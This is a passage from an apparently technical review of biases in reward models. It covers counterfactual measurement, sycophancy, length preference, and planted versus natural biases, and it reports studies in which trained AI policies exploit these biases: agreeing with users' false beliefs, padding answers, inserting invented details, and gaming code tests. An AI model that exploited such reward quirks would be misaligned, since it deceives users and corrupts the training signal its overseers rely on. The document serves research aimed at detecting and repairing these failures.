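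A counterfactual pair avoids this by comparing two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the feature. Atticus Wang and colleagues define the strength of a reward model's bias towards a feature A as the average difference in score over such pairs:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\,\big]$$

If a reward model were just a reference score plus a constant bonus, R(A) would equal the bonus size c.

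For some features, a program can make pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, for instance by removing the bold markers from a text. For jargon or flattery, a language model has to rewrite the response, and it usually changes other things too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else they ask it to change. If correct spelling raises the reward by 0.5 points, and a rewrite adds flattery but also fixes the typos, flattery will seem to raise the reward by 0.5 even if it has no effect.

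Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. They compare the flattering rewrite with a second rewrite, which removes the flattery from the first. Both texts now have correct spelling, so the 0.5 from spelling cancels. They prove that this gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those side effects add to the score independently of the feature.

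The first assumption fails when a side effect comes with the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting to study five features, including length. In its example of a lengthened response, a short sentence about exercise becomes a long one with more technical words, more hedging and new details such as "30 minutes daily". Rewriting it back to a short sentence would probably remove all of these, so the measured effect of length would include their effects.

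Atticus Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies and require a significant effect with at least two of them. This guards against the quirks of one rewriter but not a habit all three share. They mostly compare a rewrite with the original response, which saves money but loses the cancellation. As a partial safeguard, they tell the rewriters not to correct mistakes.

Another check is to test an explanation in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. If an explanation is right, adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Generally polishing a response while editing it raises the score in both cases, which helps a wrong explanation pass the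 first test but makes it fail the second. Even after training on feedback from these tests, the explainers passed both only 38 to 48% of the time. A plausible explanation of a reward model's scores is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it.

### Models disagree, sometimes in direction

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used 200 counterfactual pairs per feature to measure format preferences in seven models that people used to judge responses.

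| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
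| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

(Share of pairs, in %, in which the model preferred the version with the feature. With 200 pairs, figures between about 43 and 57 could be due to chance.)

Six of the seven models strongly preferred bold text. Their preference for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. Training against some biases may also strengthen others. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX after further training against biases other than list preference, prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

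The bias toward length is similarly reversed in some newer models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). A reward model that scores answers on correctness should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases, but all five deviated significantly from this. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often chose it when it was padded. Several newer models made the opposite error and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

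Results for Skywork-V2-8B, one of the newer models, also show why the method of measurement matters. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied responses in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Longer responses in that benchmark may be better, or the model may dislike padding in mathematics but not elsewhere. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

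The same caution applies to another finding by Fein and colleagues, that reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The responses were not counterfactual pairs, and text typical of a stronger model may also be better text, so the correlations may partly reflect quality rather than the contamination by style that Fein and colleagues describe.

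### The same model differs between prompts

Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to responses with lists when a user asks for a how-to guide, but Atticus Wang and colleagues found no such bias on a broad mixture of 512 prompts. Of the seven formats they tested on that mixture, only bold text raised the score. An audit that averages over all kinds of prompts could therefore miss a strong bias on one kind.

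Sycophancy depends on the prompt by definition, because a response can agree with a user only if the user has expressed a view. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues started with questions on which it scored the correct answer above the alternatives. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and recorded how often the reward model preferred that answer.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
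|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (the Skywork-V2-8B above) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Without the suggestion, every model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model fits the usual picture of sycophancy, since it favors the user's answer almost always when the user is right and more than half the time when the user is wrong. DeBERTa doesn't fit, because when the user named the answer it had already scored highest, it scored a different answer highest 40% of the time. A bias toward agreement can't explain that. Much of DeBERTa's 63% in the first column may come from scores that change whenever the prompt changes.

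He and colleagues list plain, upfront answers with little unnecessary commentary among the general preferences of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. But they list padding and material the user didn't ask for among its suspected biases. Either this model also rewards different things on different prompts, or some of the explanations are wrong.

### Some of the preference is justified

Natural reward model biases usually involve features that are sometimes useful. A longer answer may contain more information, and numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference is excessive. A planted bonus for "Yes, you are right." can be unrelated to quality because researchers choose where to put the phrase.

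Bharadwaj and colleagues measure bias against human judgements. They collected three ratings for each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority verdict with the preferences of four reward models and three judges. Models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

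Across all five features, the average disagreement was 39.4%. Disagreement alone does not show a bias, because two raters who each independently choose the flattering response half the time will disagree on half the pairs, even though neither prefers flattery overall. The reward models' results on sycophancy resemble this case, in that the models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. The three judges give clearer evidence of bias, since they preferred flattery in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

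Researchers can say how a reward model should treat hedging without asking anyone for their preferences. A correct answer should beat a hedged correct answer, which should beat any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer should beat a confident wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer made the models choose a confident wrong answer more often, which lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

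Reward models may still favor some expressions of uncertainty. He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B, including a preference for precise uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", even when nothing supports the numbers. The two results concern different models, but a single model could show both, because a precise range can sound more expert than a flat assertion, while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds less expert.

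### Biases that nobody predicted

Tests for length or flattery find only the biases that someone thought to look for. Atticus Wang and colleagues instead searched the reward model Skywork-V2-8B for biases without a fixed list. A language model proposes features that the reward model might score highly, based on responses and their scores, and other models rewrite responses to add each feature. The search keeps the features that raise the reward most while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, picks the version without them. It then generates variations on these features and repeats the process.

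The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in 7 of them. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending a reply about Python code with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and putting three spaces between words.

The search found triple spaces by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points, and doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. The next round narrowed extra spacing to triple spaces, which raised the score by 0.41, although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. This effect, which remains unexplained, appeared on most but not all conversational topics.

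The search also found that on questions about made-up events, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a short invented quotation from a named official. Atticus Wang and colleagues suspected a wider problem, so they wrote a more general feature by hand, which was any specific false detail. This feature raised scores by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the responses with false details in only 16% of pairs. A search may therefore describe only one instance of a broader bias.

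Some of the other candidates may have yet another explanation. In several published examples, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence, such as a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional. The reward model may give a higher score for the suggestion itself, or it may score almost anything above a bare refusal. Adding an unrelated but harmless sentence to the same refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

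Finding a bias in a reward model also doesn't show that a policy will exploit it. Atticus Wang and colleagues point out that some of these features may be very far from anything the starting policy writes.

### Where the biases come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from their four reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If the labels depended on nothing else, the ideal reward model would learn a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

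Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify such imbalances. On their counterfactual pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Part of this gap could arise without amplification, because even a bonus of 0.18 decides every comparison between responses that differ only in jargon, as with planted bold text. Counting wins is therefore a poor measure of a bias's size, which determines how strongly optimisation favours the feature. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 multiplies the odds of jargon by about 6, while a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of structure by about 600.

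Small imbalances in the training data don't always predict even the direction of a model's bias. In the data used to train FsfairX, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of preferred responses and 15.9% of rejected ones, and the model is biased against them. They were also slightly rarer in preferred responses in the data used for Zephyr-Beta, at 22.5% against 24.0%, but that model favored the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time.

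Preference labels come from people or language models, whose preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues found that both favoured long responses, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels can therefore acquire a bias that the human labellers did not have. The labelling instructions also matter. Format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, than in datasets with a single overall verdict.

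Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may prefer sycophantic responses because they find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Given the second possibility, they conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they don't test this. In their analysis, whether the learned reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that labellers choose it, so a majority for agreement isn't enough. For example, if labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is dangerous, the average log-odds is −0.09 and the learned reward slightly favours correction.

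A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so it has some preferences before it sees any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Two of the models were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, yet one scored "Freedom" highest and the other "Love".

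To rule out other differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 training pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data.

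The original language models already show the same difference. For any two models, β times the log ratio of their probabilities for a response is a reward that would turn the first model into the second under the standard objective. Christian and colleagues calculated a version of this reward for 21 Gemma-Llama pairs, weighted to ignore words neither model would produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

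These are differences in values where neither answer is wrong, so they don't fit the definition of a bias as clearly as a preference for false details does. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, but it does show that the same preference data can produce reward models that favor different values. Fein and colleagues' results on sycophancy are consistent with this. The two 8B Skywork models they tested share a training procedure but have different base models, and one sided with wrong users 24% of the time and the other 31%.

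The overcorrection for length shows that curating data can reverse a bias. The loss function may matter too. Christian and colleagues tested two reward models from another group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, whose training deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text. The difference between them remained large after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Preserving that ability plausibly preserved the base model's biases as well, but the two groups' models differed in other ways, so this needs a direct test.

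### When does optimisation increase agreement?

Sycophancy is the natural bias with the most developed theory of what happens next. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how the optimal policy's behaviour on a prompt differs from the starting policy's. Let a be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. With β as the KL penalty,

$$P^*(a=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(a=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(a,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

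Agreement therefore increases exactly when the average of e^{r/β} is higher among the starting policy's agreeing responses than among its corrections. When optimisation is weak, this simplifies. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, and agreeing responses score Δ points higher on average, the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

The sign of the change depends only on which kind of response has the higher average score, but its size also depends on how close the starting policy's agreement rate p is to one half. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a policy that agrees half the time but about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, so a model that already states the facts consistently changes little.

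Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because e^{r/β} gives most weight to the highest scores when β is small. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 2. Agreement then scores only 0.2 on average. If the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 13% of the time at β = 1 but 79% of the time at β = 0.2, where it favours the charming responses. A reward model could therefore score corrections higher on average and still make a strongly optimised policy sycophantic.

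Shapira and colleagues estimate that agreement outscores correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Their prompts were factual questions to which they added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they compared the average score of 64 responses that endorsed the mistake with the average score of 64 that corrected it. The rates were slightly higher for the challenge. One weakness is that they instructed the model to agree or to correct, while the formula concerns responses that the starting policy writes without such instructions. Instructed responses may be better or worse written.

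They then tested the prediction with best-of-N sampling. Using one language model's responses, they divided the prompts by whether agreeing or disagreeing with the user had scored higher, then sampled new responses from another model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others. The formula is exact, so the test mainly shows that a preference measured on one model's responses carried over to another's.

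Although the reward favoured correction on most prompts, a related model trained with PPO agreed with users more often overall than it had before reinforcement learning. The formula allows this because small decreases in agreement on many prompts can be outweighed by large increases on a few where the starting policy was undecided or some agreeing responses scored very highly.

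## How closely do planted biases resemble natural ones?

A planted bonus for a fixed phrase is the same size on every prompt, so it can't produce this mixture of small decreases and large increases. Experimenters do take the kinds of bias they plant from real cases. Xuekang Wang and colleagues chose CHERRL's four biases using a published classification of judge biases. They also cite earlier training runs in which policies picked up self-praise or a flattering tone without a planted reward for it. But a planted bias can still differ in most ways from the natural bias that shares its name.

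| Property | Common planted design | Natural biases |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed phrase or layout | A surface feature or the meaning of the answer |
| Number | One per run | Several at once, some of them correlated |
| Relation to quality | Experimenters choose or measure it | Often partly justified |
| Variation between prompts | None | Size varies, and sometimes direction |
| Strength | Experimenters choose it | From barely measurable to large |
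| Starting frequency | Varies, and papers rarely report it | From almost never to every response |
| Known to the designers | Yes | Often not |

The middle column describes common practice, but there are exceptions. Sahoo's reward for endorsing a wrong answer depends on the response's meaning, and Zhang and colleagues used training pairs to plant format preferences that varied between responses.

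Planted and natural biases overlap in strength. The ideal bonus from an 80/20 placement is 1.39 points, which lies between Skywork-V2-8B's natural bonuses of 0.41 for triple spaces and 2.52 for specific false details. If that model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with triple spaces wins 60% of comparisons against otherwise equal responses, and one with specific false details wins 93%. CHERRL's bonus of 0.5 is on a different scale, but dividing each bonus by the spread of reference scores among responses to the same prompt would make them comparable.

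Experiments with one planted bias probably understate how often hacking happens at all. He et al. listed six suspected biases in a single reward model. If a policy had a 30% chance of finding each one during a training run, and these chances were independent, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Two of CHERRL's eight runs showed no hacking, but a policy facing an ordinary judge can exploit whichever bias it finds first.

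Planted biases can differ from natural ones in how often the starting policy already produces the rewarded behavior. The policy may never write triple spaces, so it may never discover that a planted bias rewards them. A natural bias toward length doesn't have this problem, because the policy already writes responses of different lengths.

More preference data can strengthen a planted bias but weaken one inherited from the pretrained model. The reward model learns a planted bias from altered preference pairs, so it learns the bias better as it sees more of them, whereas an inherited bias is present before preference training begins and can shrink during it. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same data, each model moved away from the values it had started with. The Gemma model came to score words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while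 the Llama model moved towards "families" and away from "accuracy". Stopping training early would therefore tend to leave more of an inherited bias and less of a planted one.

### Sycophancy: agreement can be correct

Deleting "Yes, you are right." from the front of an answer leaves the answer intact, but real agreement can't be separated from the answer. When a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the response agrees, the agreement is the answer, and it is wrong. The same agreement would have been right if the user had suggested Canberra.

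In the best-known planted version of sycophancy, the user's suggestion is always correct. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy by searching the policy's responses for a particular phrase, so a policy could get the worst possible score without saying anything false. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with false beliefs as sycophancy, so their definition would exclude this behavior.

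The difference also shows up in what an ideal reward model should learn. Suppose that one response agrees with the user's suggestion, the other contradicts it, and exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of users who are right, and let e be the reward model's own evidence for the suggestion, as a log-likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the agreeing response is the right one are

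$$e + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If users are right 80% of the time, a reward model should give agreement a bonus of 1.39 points, the same bonus it would learn for a phrase with an 80/20 placement. But only the bonus for the phrase is a mistake. The phrase predicts the label only because experimenters put it there, and a policy can write it in front of any answer without making the answer more accurate. The information in agreement comes from the user's suggestion, which the policy can't change, so a policy that always agrees is right 80% of the time.

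Only the part of the bonus beyond ln(q/(1 − q)) is a bias, where q is the fraction of users who are right, so the same bonus can be more biased with some users than with others. Suppose a reward model's own evidence is one point against the user's suggestion. With the bonus of 1.39, it favors the suggestion by 0.39 points, which is the better bet if 80% of users are right. If only half are right, the correct bonus is zero and favoring the suggestion is a mistake. Some of the sycophancy that Fein and colleagues measured could therefore be reasonable deference on questions where the reward model was unsure, and this kind of test can't distinguish that from flattery.

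Some evidence suggests that reward models represent the two kinds of bias differently. Fein and colleagues could reduce biases about length, hedging and answer position by removing a single direction from a reward model's activations, but sycophancy was hard to remove this way. They suggest that biases like sycophancy are harder to remove because they correlate with real quality and with one another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes surface sycophancy, which simple penalties can fix, from a deeper kind. A planted bias toward a fixed opening phrase belongs with the surface kind.

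Experimenters could more closely imitate a natural bias toward agreeing with the user by collecting prompts in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and marking the agreeing response as preferred more often than the facts justify. The planted bias would then be an excess of agreement over a known correct amount, and experimenters could measure the damage by counting wrong answers against an answer key.

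### Length: a preference that levels off

Researchers usually plant a length bias by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points per word or token. In natural length preferences, the effect of each extra token varies. In their review, Lamparth and colleagues cite one study in which the relation between length and reward flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens, and another in which scores rose with length when the extra tokens carried real information.

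The shape of a length bias affects what a policy learns. A flat bonus of c per 100 tokens adds c to the reward when an answer grows from 100 to 200 tokens, and another c when it grows from 400 to 500. If the preference instead levels off, for example as c(1 − e^{−n/100}) for an answer of n tokens, the first extension adds 0.23c and the second only 0.012c, about a twentieth as much. A policy trained on the levelling curve would lengthen its short answers and then mostly stop, while one trained on the flat bonus would keep adding length until the KL penalty, falling quality or a hard limit stopped it.

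This affects how to read Lamparth and colleagues' own training runs, which added a length penalty to Skywork-V2-8B's score. Responses averaged 204 tokens without the penalty, and the limit was 256. If Skywork's preference for longer responses also flattens at around 100 tokens, most of the penalty applied in a range where little natural preference remained to cancel, so it would have acted more as a new bias towards short answers than as a correction.

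Natural length preferences also depend on the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt, then correlated length with reward among the responses to the same prompt:

| Reward model | General requests (AlpacaEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (Skywork-V2-8B) | +0.134 | +0.022 |
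| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 |

For the four newer models, the correlation is close to zero in mathematics, and for three of them its sign differs between the two columns. Pooling the responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts gives an average absolute correlation of 0.316, three times the within-prompt average of 0.103. The pooled figure partly reflects differences between prompts, which are irrelevant when a policy chooses among answers to one prompt. A planted bonus based on the pooled figure would therefore probably be too strong.

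These correlations also don't isolate bias, because length can indicate extra information in one response and doubt in another. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write more when they are unsure, because they hedge and elaborate, and that these longer answers tend to be worse. They also cite a case where trying to remove the link between length and preference from the training data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A flat bonus per word rewards length equally in all of these cases.

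### Do length and sycophancy move together?

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to exploit weaknesses in one of three areas (sycophancy, length, and code that games its tests), then tested them in the others. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, a policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also did more of the other, and the two kinds of exploit occupied almost the same region of the reward model's internal representations. A detector trained on one of these two kinds recognised the other fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Detectors scored 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred between code gaming and either of the other two.

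The policies' behaviour spread even between areas with little in common. Training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, so part of each increase could come from reinforcement learning in general. A control policy trained for just as long on a sound reward would show how much.

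Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite relation between length and sycophancy in finished models. They used 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, including only posts where the forum had judged the poster at fault. Another language model had labelled whether each response endorsed the poster. Among responses to the same post, and after adjusting for differences between models, those that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). Without these adjustments, endorsing responses were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

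The result depends on how sycophancy is measured. In a separate query, the models had also given a one-word verdict on each post. Responses from models that cleared the poster were only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. The two measures agreed on 72.1% of responses. The data are also observational, and telling people they did nothing wrong may take less explaining than telling them what they did wrong. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the length exploit was verbosity, so a policy could be both sycophantic and verbose.

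Lamparth and colleagues directly tested whether a planted length penalty affects sycophancy by measuring how often each policy abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate was 58% without a penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one, with margins of about six points either way. Shortening the answers therefore had no clear effect on sycophancy. They suggest there was little room for an increase because the untrained model already gave in 65% of the time.

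A single planted bias can reveal some kinds of coupling, and a simple model shows which. Suppose that length and agreement vary across the starting policy's responses like two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Lamparth and colleagues use the same kind of model in a simulation. If the reward pays c points per standard deviation of length and nothing for agreement, the optimal policy shifts the averages by

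$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\rho\, c}{\beta}$$

With c/β = 2 and ρ = 0.3, length rises by two standard deviations and agreement by 0.6. If ρ is −0.3, as the Reddit data might suggest, agreement falls by 0.6. Researchers can detect this coupling with one planted bonus if they also measure features they didn't reward. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", for example, it also found more iron and rivers in the stories.

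If a reward model represents flattery and padding in nearly the same way, training it to reward one may raise its score for the other. A bonus from a separate program can't reveal this coupling, because the reference score never changes. Researchers could test for it by altering training pairs to train a reward model to favor long answers, then scoring counterfactual pairs that differ in how much they agree with the user. Studying competition between biases, in which exploiting one delays exploiting another, requires planting at least two biases in the same run.

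A planted bias can also spread to new kinds of prompt. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in a way that rewarded choosing option A. Several of the models then chose A more often on questions about biology, logic and management. That test had only 50 questions, but a second result is hard to attribute to chance. Moving the same harmful option into or out of position A changed how often the biased model chose it by roughly 84 percentage points, but barely affected the control models' choices. These results show one bias spreading across topics, which is easier to establish than one bias producing another.

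### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

Computer vision researchers have planted shortcuts for years, mostly to test explanation methods, which are meant to show what a classifier's decision depends on. The shortcuts that image classifiers learn naturally resemble those of reward models. For example, one network that seemed to detect hip fractures relied partly on which scanner had taken the picture.

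Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether post hoc explanation tools still work when the user doesn't know what to look for. Their training images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and they planted a shortcut in the images for one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class. For a normal model, fewer than 10% could move.

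The researchers tested three families of tools. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that influenced a decision, concept activation measures how much the model depends on a concept that the user names, and training point ranking lists the training images that mattered most. The first two families detected shortcuts that the researchers knew about and could see in the image, but did much worse on the blur. When the researchers examined only images without the shortcut, as someone unaware of it might, none of the tools reliably distinguished a faulty model from a normal one. Feature attribution also raised false alarms about normal models.

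A study with 200 people had similar results. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and only some were warned that it might rely on a shortcut. No tool helped the unwarned participants notice the problem, and only concept activation helped those who were warned, and only when the shortcut was visible.

Earlier, tools had found planted shortcuts when the tester knew what to look for, but those successes didn't carry over to users who lacked that knowledge. The tools also looked best on the most visible shortcut, a hospital tag in the image. An opening phrase in text is similarly easy to see, while a preference for plausible false details is more like blur, which is harder to notice.

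However, Adebayo and colleagues planted their unknown shortcuts too, so their study separates known from unknown shortcuts but doesn't test natural ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, concluding that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare explanations from a model that has the shortcut with explanations from one that doesn't. Someone auditing a single reward model usually has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with.

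### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to measure a natural bias, plant a copy of it in a reward that lacks it, and compare the two training runs. No published study appears to have done this. In a partly similar study, He and colleagues wrote biases found in a reward model into new training pairs, but they put the biases in the rejected responses to teach the model to ignore them. Lyu and colleagues' finding about exposure concerns natural, though fairly crude, flaws in judges, but they planted no copies of these flaws for comparison.

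Differences in timing between curves from different papers can't show how closely planted biases resemble natural ones, because the papers also use different models, tasks and definitions. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the true measure of performance followed the proxy for a long time before sycophancy made them diverge. With length bias, true performance peaked early and then fell. In CHERRL, the polite closing line took hold first and self-praise last.

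The gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, in which a small proxy reward model learns to imitate a larger gold model, would make the missing experiment feasible. Once the two models' scores are on the same scale, the proxy's error on any response is the difference between them. Researchers could estimate how much of that error depends on length, agreement and a few other features, then add only this part to the gold score as a planted bias. They would train one policy on this biased score and another on the real proxy. If the gold score peaked and fell at about the same point in both runs, the planted features would be a good stand-in for the natural errors. If it fell much further with the real proxy, something other than those features would be causing much of the drop. The test would still leave out biases that come from human labellers, because the proxy learns from the gold model's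 scores.

### When does resemblance matter?

A planted bias doesn't have to look natural to settle a causal question, because a comparison with control runs shows what the bonus did. An artificial bias can also provide a counterexample. One clear case of reward hacking under a KL penalty of a certain size disproves the claim that a penalty of that size prevents it, whether the planted bias favors flattery or the phrase "feel free".

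Experimenters can also vary most of the properties in the first table. Li and colleagues varied the placement rate, Ng and colleagues made placement depend on whether the user was right, and Zhang and colleagues planted two formats at once. If one team plants the bias and another has to find it, the investigators can even start without knowing what it is.

Varying a property of a planted bias is worthwhile because doing so can reverse a conclusion. In Lamparth and colleagues' simulation, each response consists of three numbers. The true reward depends on one of them, while the simulated labellers also reward the other two, which are spurious features. Stopping the reward from favouring one spurious feature raised the true reward by 0.16 when that feature had a correlation of −0.5 with quality, and lowered it by 0.16 when the correlation was +0.5. An experimenter who tried only a feature unrelated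 to quality would have seen no change and might have concluded that the correction was harmless.

Different claims require resemblance in different properties:

| Claim | Where the planted bias must resemble the natural one |
|---|---|
| This bonus caused this behaviour | Nowhere |
| Reward hacking can happen despite a given safeguard | Nowhere |
| Hacking usually starts after so many steps | Starting frequency, strength, number |
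| One kind of bias does more harm than another | Relation to quality, strength, variation between prompts |
| A repair will work on reward models in use | Trigger, relation to quality, number |
| An auditor will find biases in reward models in use | Trigger, number, whether the auditor knows what to look for |

The choice of trigger probably affects how well a repair works more than how soon the policy learns to exploit the bias. The policy receives only scores during training, so it should learn to use a rare phrase and a rare kind of flattery at similar speeds if both earn the same bonus, unless one is harder to write or conflicts with the task. A repair, however, has to change how the reward model responds to the trigger, and the model may detect a fixed phrase in a much simpler way than it detects flattery.

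Failures with planted biases are often more informative than successes. A repair that can't make a reward model ignore the phrase "Yes, you are right." will probably also fail when the value of agreeing depends on whether the user is right, but success with the phrase is only weak evidence that the repair would work in that harder case. This reasoning assumes that the planted bias is the easier one, which isn't always true. A policy may find a rigid three-part layout harder to discover than a natural preference for slightly longer answers, so a run in which it never learns the layout is no evidence that it wouldn't exploit the natural preference.

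## Do repairs that remove planted biases also remove natural ones?

The evidence that repairs work is much weaker for natural biases than for a planted phrase. Two groups report that the same repair helped with both the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." and natural length bias. But it is hard to tell when a repair for length has gone far enough, because some preference for length is justified, whereas the phrase deserves no credit.

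### Equalising scores between groups

Chaoqi Wang and colleagues want a reward model whose score would stay the same if only the spurious feature of a response changed. Training for this directly would take counterfactual pairs, which they consider hard to make for features such as length, so they penalise a symptom instead. They sort the training responses into groups by the feature, such as with and without the phrase, or several ranges of length. The loss then includes a term that grows when the groups' scores are distributed differently:

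$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big)$$

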